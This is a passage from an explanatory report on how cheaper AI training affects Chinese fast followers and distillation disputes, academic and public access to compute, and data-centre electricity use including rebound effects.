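The price advantage of the Chinese models has proved easier to match. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI halved the price of two of its models for large business customers, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Even before then, Chinese models were not always cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of them, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.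 These prices for using a model depend on profit margins and running costs as well as training costs.

### Inventing and copying methods

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. Such a developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Each approach would have to help the smaller developer more than the leaders, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

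A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed a more compact form of attention and a way to do reinforcement learning with less compute. A small developer can also take more risks with an untested design, because a failed run costs it less. But new methods have to be tested at scale, and the leading developers can afford far more tests. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for living costs, the difference is still about twofold.

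Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, which are among the most important advances of the past decade. They had more researchers as well as more compute, so this record doesn't prove that compute was the reason. But it is evidence that poorer developers won't regularly out-invent them, as is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest savings grow with scale.

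Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, because the copier knows that the goal is reachable and skips most of the failed attempts. A small academic team produced RoseTTAFold within seven months of learning what DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 could do, though the team knew only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Similarly, several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's very rough guess for o1.

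Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research compute for experiments, which they wouldn't need to do if the leaders' methods were easy to obtain. The leaders also learn from their followers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a good deal of what they learn, and OpenAI and Anthropic can read it and hire staff from both companies. If a follower publishes a cheaper training method, other followers therefore benefit a great deal but get no closer to the frontier.

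### Training on a leader's outputs

Distillation works differently because only developers behind the frontier can learn from a stronger rival's model. The developer sends many prompts to the stronger model, collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model to produce similar text. Distillation in the original, stricter sense means training the weaker model on the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train on that instead, which is a cruder method. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

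The method needs little data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all, to transfer R1's reasoning into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On competition mathematics, the resulting models did as well as ordinary models that had used orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they matched ordinary models that had used several times as much.

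A broad set of abilities is harder to transfer. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also helped reduce the number of tokens it needed. OpenAI distils its large models into "mini" versions that probably have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

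Distillation also becomes less effective as the student gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the distilled Qwen models scored 62% with 32 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 34% with 1.5 billion. On the easier mathematics test, even the smallest scored 84%, compared with R1's 97%. A narrow skill can therefore fit into a much smaller and cheaper model than general ability can. To get the strongest reasoning, a developer still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error.

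American companies and officials have turned the practice into a political dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the summary of Anthropic's post in ziyunli's *AI-assisted annotations*. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million of them. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, the total is 160 billion tokens, which is about 1% of the text that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on but 40 times as much as DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

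After the release of Kimi K3, the director of the White House science office accused Moonshot, without publishing any proof, of distilling it from Fable 5. According to the blogger ignacyr, Moonshot answered that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. That is a good argument that K3 didn't learn mostly from Fable 5, since pretraining a model of that size takes much longer. But Moonshot could still have trained K3 on a few billion tokens of Fable 5's output at a late stage, or used older Claude models earlier.

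On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters (November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, and Anthropic complains that its rivals did so on a large scale through false accounts.

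The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects argues that it contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", and credits Moonshot with competent work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. Smuggled Nvidia chips, which Axios mentions, may be another factor.

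Outside attempts to measure the effect of distillation have settled little. Some analysts compare the words and phrases that models overuse, on the theory that a distilled model inherits them from its teacher. By this test, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. scaling01 looked for when Chinese progress sped up and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had improved faster than American developers on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could heavy tuning to a popular index or the fact that following is easier than leading. scaling01 had also picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

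A rough calculation shows why both sides could have a point. Suppose that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, which is at the lower end of "several-fold". If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a factor of three is worth

ln 3 / ln 10 ≈ 0.48 years

or nearly six months. That is about as long as the whole delay on most of the measures above, so losing access to the leaders' outputs might roughly double it. The estimate is crude, partly because the tenfold rate already includes some gains from distillation. But it suggests that distillation can be a minor part of the work of building a model like Kimi K3 and still make a large difference to when the model appears.

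### Fast followers and incumbents

The evidence that cheaper training has created new frontier developers is weak. Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and early 2026 came from an American company. xAI, founded only in 2023, got close to the lead, but it did so by spending heavily on chips and running the largest training runs on record. Its Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same.

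Efficiency gains have helped followers much more than leaders. In November 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking became the most capable Chinese model, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were producing leading open-weight models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot took turns leading this group between April and July 2026. None of them has a budget close to that of OpenAI or Anthropic, and they could not have trained such models without years of better methods and cheaper chips. They also release the weights, so many more organisations can use a near-frontier model without training one.

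These followers are still large companies. Z.ai had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026 but revenue of only $105 million the year before, so investors were paying for most of its research. Following the leaders also seems to be getting more expensive. Moonshot got close to the frontier with Kimi K3 by making it much larger than its previous models, and the next round may require another increase. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because Chinese companies have trouble getting chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's largest site in Tennessee. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap may already be widening.

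The incumbents have kept the lead in capability because they use the same methods with more compute. It is less certain that cheaper training has raised their income. A follower six months behind that charges 40% less can take customers who don't need the best model, and the September price cuts suggest that the incumbents felt this pressure. So far, cheaper training has mainly added fast followers, perhaps half a dozen, and has probably reduced the incumbents' pricing power more than their technical lead.

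## What cheaper training does for universities, small firms and poorer countries

Moonshot and Z.ai have smaller budgets than OpenAI and Anthropic, but much larger ones than most universities and small firms. A typical university researcher works with about four chips at a time, and many small firms and universities in poorer countries have fewer. These groups can get a capable model by training one, adapting an open-weight model, or paying a company to run one. All three options have become much cheaper. But a model trained on a small budget is still far behind the frontier, so most of the benefit has come from models that richer developers trained.

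### The compute gap between academia and industry

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their presence at the major AI conferences since the rise of deep learning in 2012. The paper called the growing gap between large firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide" and attributed it to computing power.

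*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that academic labs' share of large models, meaning those in the top quarter for compute at the time, fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

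Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. Most had between one and eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample was small and recruited through word of mouth and social media, but a much larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found similarly limited hardware. It covered 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024, and the median paper used four GPUs. The true number is probably somewhat higher. Fewer than a fifth of the papers gave a figure, and nearly half of the researchers Hao and colleagues surveyed reported using more GPUs than their paper stated.

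The typical number of GPUs hardly changed over those years. Meanwhile, according to Allen and Taufer, the training compute of notable models doubled about every five months, which comes to 28-fold in two years. An academic's four chips can do more than before, but they provide a shrinking fraction of the compute a leading company uses.

Universities also differ a lot in research spending and computing resources. At American computing departments that award doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Australian universities have an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computers, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). In *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a faculty member describes university PCs as too old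 to run modern deep learning models.

### Training a model for under $100

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how much less it now costs to train a small language model. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible. They start from the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026) counts 77 successive records, which cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. At about $24 an hour for the eight chips, the cost fell from $18 to less than 60 cents.

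Much of this 31-fold gain came from catching up with known methods. The record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and it only halved over the next 14 months. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and 1.6 to their own inventions. But one of those inventions was the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot and Z.ai later used in large models. The contest is therefore good evidence for the hope in "Green AI" that people with little compute can still do important research. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that almost all of the algorithmic gains came from doing fewer operations.

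Karpathy's nanochat matches the full-size GPT-2 in about three hours for $73. Karpathy estimates that the cost of doing this has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The run takes 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, according to the project documentation on Mintlify. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP is 2.3 million times larger and, at the same price per operation, would cost about $170 million, not counting the experiments that come before it.

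University hardware can train models larger than GPT-2, but it can take weeks. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, used 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training and calculated that four A100 chips, a common type in universities, could repeat the run in 18 days with better software settings, compared with 41 days with the default ones. The 18-day run would use less than half the original chip time, with no change to the training recipe. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days even with the best settings, far longer than most academics can keep the chips.

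Such a machine could train a model as good as GPT-4 by mid-2027 if the compute needed falls tenfold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023. This estimate assumes four A100s running for 18 days at half their peak speed, which do about 10^21 operations, roughly a twenty-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. But the tenfold rate comes from much larger models. For training a model at GPT-2's level, METR cites two analyses in which algorithmic efficiency improved only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. At that pace the wait would be about 20 years. The slower rate fits the earlier evidence that the largest savings appear only at large scale, so a university that plans its research around the tenfold rate is likely to be disappointed.

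### Adapting an open-weight model

Most academics don't try to train a model from scratch. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined dealt mainly with pretraining, while 36% dealt with adapting or analysing models after pretraining and 49% with how models run. The papers most often used Meta's open-weight LLaMA models. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task, needs far less compute than pretraining because the model can already process language.

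Efficiency research helps these groups indirectly, when companies such as DeepSeek release their models' weights. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to a 2025 review by Epoch AI. A clinic or law firm can run such a model on its own machine and keep its records private. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) lists this privacy as an advantage, along with lower running costs and possibly easier auditing.

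The strongest open models are too large for this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. An A100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need 18 just to load the model. Users also depend on a company's decision to keep releasing weights, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies can steer academic research through what they choose to release.

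### Paying to use a model

Using AI models has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

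The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

This is the rate at which using a model gets cheaper, not training one. A developer pays for training once, while a customer pays for the chip time of each answer plus the seller's margin. The customer's price can fall because of faster chips, better serving software or a price war, none of which reduces the operations needed to train a model. It can even fall because the developer spent more on training, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Some of the fall may also be a subsidy, as Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, noted that AI companies are making large losses and that investors are covering part of the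 cost.

Other measures show slower falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's figure is lower than Roodman and Bye's mainly because they follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold figure.

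A small firm's savings therefore depend on which models it buys. A firm that has a fixed job, such as sorting customer emails, and switches each year to the cheapest model that can do it can save close to what Roodman and Bye report. A firm that always buys a top model saves little, because new models tend to cost about as much as the ones they replace. The average list price of the models Zhu tracked rose slightly.

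### Scrutiny, local languages and competition

Academics can check claims that companies have little reason to check. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images and text, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective. More careful experiments about three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues use this case to argue that more groups should be able to afford pretraining, since testing such a claim means training several models that differ in only one respect. Cheaper training helps with this, at least for questions that researchers can study with small models.

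Cheaper training helps less with testing the newest models. Reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, so a thorough evaluation keeps getting more expensive even as older capabilities get cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this tension. Outside safety researchers may not be able to afford a full test of this year's abilities, although they can now study last year's very cheaply.

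Good research doesn't always need much compute. Hao and colleagues found that a paper's citations were only modestly linked to the number of GPUs behind it, and more strongly linked to the total speed of the hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading conferences on language processing. Compute may still be important, because academics who can't afford an experiment choose another topic, and the papers they would have written aren't in the data.

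There is little evidence on whether cheaper training helps local languages. Besiroglu and colleagues list under-resourced languages among the subjects that companies neglect because they bring in little money, but they do so to recommend public funding and don't show that cheaper training has helped. For many of these languages the main shortage is text, which cheaper computation can't supply. Adapting a model that has already learned from other languages is probably more promising than training a new one.

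Small firms gain most clearly from being able to build on models that others have trained. A firm can sell a service that runs on someone else's open weights, and Zhu's price data cover 86 providers, far more than the number of companies that train near-frontier models. This creates competition in products and hosting, but not many new developers of large models, because those need engineers as well as chips. Besiroglu and colleagues describe large training runs in which dedicated staff had to deal with hardware failures by hand, while a typical doctoral project has one student or a small team.

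Cheap experiments also reduce the need for grants. A student can run a $73 experiment without one. Allen and Taufer describe how much time researchers spend applying for grants and administering them, and applications are becoming less likely to succeed. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26%. Cheaper experiments help little where researchers lack even a basic GPU, as in Bangladesh. According to the study, funding bodies and university administrators are partly to blame there, along with a general lack of money.

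### Public computing programmes

Governments can also widen access by giving researchers chips. This doesn't require publishing frontier training methods, and governments can choose which researchers and projects to support. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving priority to work on safety, interpretability and neglected public needs. They also propose letting outsiders test companies' models under controlled conditions, which would allow some scrutiny without releasing the weights.

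The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models from public bodies and companies. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run, as Bruch (2026) reports. The award pays for running and coordinating NAIRR but excludes hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so it adds no chips. Anthropic spends $35 million on compute in about eight hours, at its third-quarter rate as estimated in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although the comparison is a little unfair because the award isn't meant to buy compute.

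Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post for grant applicants, puts the combined capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. If this refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an equal split among 900 teams would give each about four modern chips, as many as the typical academic already has. The whole system, running as a single machine at a third of its peak speed, would take two and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

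Britain and the European Union are paying for hardware directly. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million. With no other users, it could provide as many chip-hours in three weeks as DeepSeek-V3's training used. The British government aims to expand the programme's capacity twentyfold by 2030. The EU's "AI Factories", with 19 sites chosen by October 2025, give start-ups and small firms access to public supercomputers. In 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for a few "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. One gigafactory could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks, so public compute on that scale could be used to train near-frontier models as well as to study them.

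More computing capacity doesn't automatically reach the people who lack it. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national systems. They had the staff to write applications and the experience to use large machines. ACCESS, the programme that now allocates much of this time, has served more than 2,000 institutions, and its NSF award ends in 2027.

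National programmes also mainly serve a country's own researchers. A Swiss academic told Khandelwal and colleagues that Swiss universities would soon share a pool of H100s, which turned out to number 10,000. An academic in Oman told them that GPUs were hard to find anywhere in the Middle East. Researchers at a university in Dhaka can't count on getting computing time in San Diego or Bristol, but they can download papers and model weights. If governments restricted publication and offered public compute instead, researchers in poorer countries would probably lose the most.

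## Whether cheaper training lowers energy use

Public computing programmes widen access by adding chips, which increases electricity demand. A planned European gigafactory with about 100,000 chips would draw more than 100 megawatts. Cheaper training methods can widen access without increasing the electricity needed for any single model, but a developer that halves the electricity for one run can use the saving on a second run or a larger one. Total electricity use falls only if demand for training and for the finished models grows by less than the saving.

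### From operations to electricity

The electricity for a training run depends on how long the chips run, how much power they draw, and what else the building has to power:

electricity = chip-hours × power per chip × server factor × PUE

As in the cost formula, the number of chip-hours is the FLOP count divided by the product of the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. The server factor covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around the AI chips. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and losses in power distribution.

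DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and each of its chips draws up to 0.7 kilowatts (kW):

2,788,000 hours × 0.7 kW ≈ 1.95 million kWh, or about 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

This estimate covers only the chips. A data centre's total energy use also depends on its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the energy used by the whole site to the energy used by its computing equipment. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run sites. If we roughly assume that the rest of the server uses half as much energy as the chips, the total is 3.5 GWh at a PUE of 1.2 and 4.7 GWh at a PUE of 1.6. The true figure could be lower, because chips draw less than their maximum power while they wait for data. The world's data centres together use 3.5 GWh about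 every four minutes.

The lower total is roughly 1 GWh for every 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, Kimi K2.5 took about 6 GWh to train and Grok 4 about 500 GWh, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, so the energy saved per model can be very large.

Fewer operations don't always save electricity in proportion. The IEA notes that moving data between chips and memory takes a growing share of the energy in large training clusters, and designs such as mixture-of-experts cut arithmetic but add communication. Hardware also improves more slowly than algorithms. Over the past decade, the number of operations leading AI chips perform per unit of energy has grown by 30 to 40% a year. Lowering a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of its total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity. This is a one-time saving,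 and builders mostly fix the PUE when they choose the cooling system and location.

### What data centres use, and how much of it is training

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, around 1.5% of the world's electricity and 17% more than in 2024. Use at AI-focused data centres, which house large numbers of specialised chips, grew by 50%. In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 950 TWh by 2030, with AI-focused centres more than tripling their use to 465 TWh. This implies that AI-focused centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that by November the IEA's projection for all data centres was roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies.

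Nobody publishes a full breakdown of this electricity into training, other research and use. The IEA states that most AI electricity now goes to running models rather than training them, but gives no percentages. It also notes that the companies that have disclosed energy per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity. Patterson and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that about two fifths of the company's machine-learning energy went to training and three fifths to use.

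The 6ND rule shows why use overtakes training for a popular model. Running a finished model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, because it needs only the prediction step. If T is the number of tokens processed in use, training and use take equal compute when

6 × N × D = 2 × N × T, or T = 3 × D

DeepSeek-V3 would have to process 44 trillion tokens for users to match the compute used in its training. *State of AI* (2026) reports that the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, had grown to over 5,400 tokens by late 2025. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If those prompts were as long as OpenRouter's, a model of V3's size would use as much compute answering them for a little over three days as it did in training. ChatGPT's prompts are probably shorter, since OpenRouter's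 customers do a lot of programming, but even at a tenth of the length it would take only about a month.

Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Suppose that two fifths of the 150 TWh goes to training and research, as at Google, and that a tenth of this goes to final runs. Final runs would then use 6 TWh a year, and a threefold cut in their compute would save 4 TWh, less than 1% of all data-centre electricity. The same cut across all training and research would save 40 TWh, or about 8%. These are guesses that combine figures from different companies and years, and they assume that developers don't reinvest any of the savings.

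Ordinary chat uses little electricity. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day would use about 3.6 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour (Wh) each. It concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for something else, such as large-scale training, video, or agents that carry out long tasks.

The largest sites now under construction should draw between 0.4 and 1.25 gigawatts (GW), based on planned investments of $20 billion to $50 billion and a cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kW for an advanced AI data centre. By comparison, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 drew about 2.6 megawatts, on the same assumptions as before. A one-gigawatt site could supply the electricity for a run of Grok 4's size in about three weeks. If it ran at full power all year, it would use 8.8 TWh, more than the 6 TWh estimated above for all final runs in 2025.

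### When a saving becomes an increase

Economists call the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%.

Suppose a new method trains the same models with k times less compute, and demand has a constant elasticity e. The price of a given amount of useful training falls to 1/k of its old level, so buyers want k^e times as much of it. Each unit now takes only 1/k of the operations. Physical compute, and the electricity for it, therefore changes by a factor of

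k^e × (1/k) = k^(e−1)

If efficiency tripled and buyers did not respond, compute would fall to 0.33 times its old level. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would fall only to 0.58, so the rebound would cancel a bit more than a third of the expected saving. At an elasticity of 1 it would not change, and at 1.5 it would rise to 1.73 times its old level. Such a rise is called backfire, or Jevons' paradox, after the economist who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

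Under the formula, any elasticity above zero cancels part of the saving, and only backfire requires an elasticity above one. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) is therefore too strict in listing elastic demand as a condition for any direct rebound.

The assumption of constant elasticity makes a big difference for large efficiency gains. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, study a related question, which is whether cryptocurrencies would save electricity if miners did useful calculations instead of useless ones. They find that total electricity use can rise, because the mining reward acts as a subsidy for the useful work. In their main model, demand follows a straight line:

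Q = 1 + γ × (1 − P)

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity, both start at 1, and γ is the elasticity at that starting point. The same linear demand curve can describe demand for training. With γ = 1.5, a 1.2-fold efficiency gain raises physical compute by 4%, but a threefold gain lowers it to 0.67 times its old level, because buyers then have most of what they want and the elasticity has dropped to 0.25. If elasticity stayed constant, the threefold gain would raise physical compute to 1.73 times its old level. An efficiency gain can therefore raise electricity use early in a market's growth but lower it once demand is nearly saturated.

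Better algorithms are more prone to rebound than chips that use less electricity. At 10 cents per kWh, V3's 3.5 GWh would cost $350,000, about 6% of its $5.6 million rental bill. A chip that used a third of the electricity but rented for nearly the same price would cut the bill by only 4%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, demand would grow by about 6%, and electricity use would fall to 0.35 times its old level. An algorithm that needs a third of the operations saves chip time as well as electricity, so it cuts the bill by nearly two-thirds and demand grows much more.

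The formula also assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at a steady price, which they currently can't. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough high-end memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. If developers buy and run every chip factories can make, a better algorithm changes what the chips achieve but has little effect on how much electricity they use. The effect on electricity use comes later, when higher or lower profits change how many factories and data centres investors build.

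### Measured elasticities

Hull and Sattath found no estimate for the matrix multiplication that AI depends on, so they collected estimates for cloud computing in general. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues have since published an estimate for language models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. The last two columns apply the formula to each estimate.

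| Market | Elasticity | Compute after a threefold gain | Compute after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Cloud servers, more recent study | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.67 to 0.94 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
| Cloud servers, spot and on-demand | About 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Language models, short run | Just above 1 (1.1 used here) | 1.12 | 1.26 |

Demirer and colleagues correctly conclude that there is "limited scope" for Jevons' paradox, but an elasticity near one also means that extra use cancels nearly all of the saving. Their estimate is preliminary and covers only the short run. Demand usually responds more over several years, as customers build new products around a lower price.

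*State of AI*, which also uses OpenRouter's data, found that demand was inelastic overall, with some signs of Jevons' paradox. It also found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, mostly because of programming. The average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400 over the same period, mostly because models wrote out more of their reasoning. Counting only requests would miss this growth.

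*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) formally models two responses to a lower price. More customers buy, and companies design products that use more computation for each task. The paper predicts that the second response will be stronger, but this prediction is based on theory rather than measurement.

The price cuts of September 2026 are a recent example. Mills reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that total spending on AI rose as the cost per token fell. Use of DeepSeek's cheap new V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter rose by 172% in a week. This fits an elasticity of demand above one, but models were also getting better, and many of V4.1 Flash's users may have switched from other models.

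All these estimates describe customers who pay to use computers or models. There seems to be no measured elasticity for developers buying compute to train models, which is the figure that matters most here. Past growth gives a crude upper estimate. Spending on frontier training has grown about threefold a year, while better algorithms (threefold a year) and cheaper chips (1.4-fold) have together cut the cost of a given result about 4.2-fold. If the falling cost had caused all of the growth in spending, the elasticity would be

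1 + ln 3 / ln 4.2 ≈ 1.8

The real figure is probably lower, because investors also had other reasons to spend more, such as the success of ChatGPT.

### The case for higher spending and the case for savings

Epoch AI expects cheaper training to raise total spending on compute, partly because getting a better model for the same money makes large runs more worthwhile, and partly because companies will use cheaper AI in place of other inputs, above all human labour. Most of DeepSeek-V3's innovations should still work at larger scales, which gives leading developers a reason to expand. Distillation gives them less reason to expand because it mainly helps followers catch up.

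The argument that cheaper training raises total spending depends on AI continuing to gain valuable new abilities. Spending on all computer hardware is about 0.6% of the American economy, while wages and other payments for work make up about 60%. If AI could do any job, companies might eventually spend as much on compute as they now spend on people, a hundredfold increase. If AI stopped improving at the level of a good chatbot, demand would level off and better algorithms would reduce spending.

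Epoch AI's historical evidence shows that spending on computing can rise or fall as computing gets cheaper. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, yet American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000. After the dot-com crash, that share fell even though computers kept getting cheaper. In AI, spending on compute has grown more than a thousandfold during the recent period of rapid algorithmic progress. Efficiency therefore doesn't always reduce spending, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the growth efficiency caused. Epoch AI also cautions against the comparison with coal, since most modern energy studies find that increased use cancels only part of the savings from efficiency.

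Spending on AI chips and the electricity they use should rise or fall roughly together. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as many operations, but each operation takes about a quarter less energy, so the electricity used per dollar of compute stays nearly constant.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* makes the stronger claim that demand from reasoning models has no natural limit because more computation keeps giving better answers. That may be true for hard research problems, but a customer who uses a model to sort emails will soon stop paying for more computation. Customers also have other things to spend their money on, so demand can't literally be unlimited.

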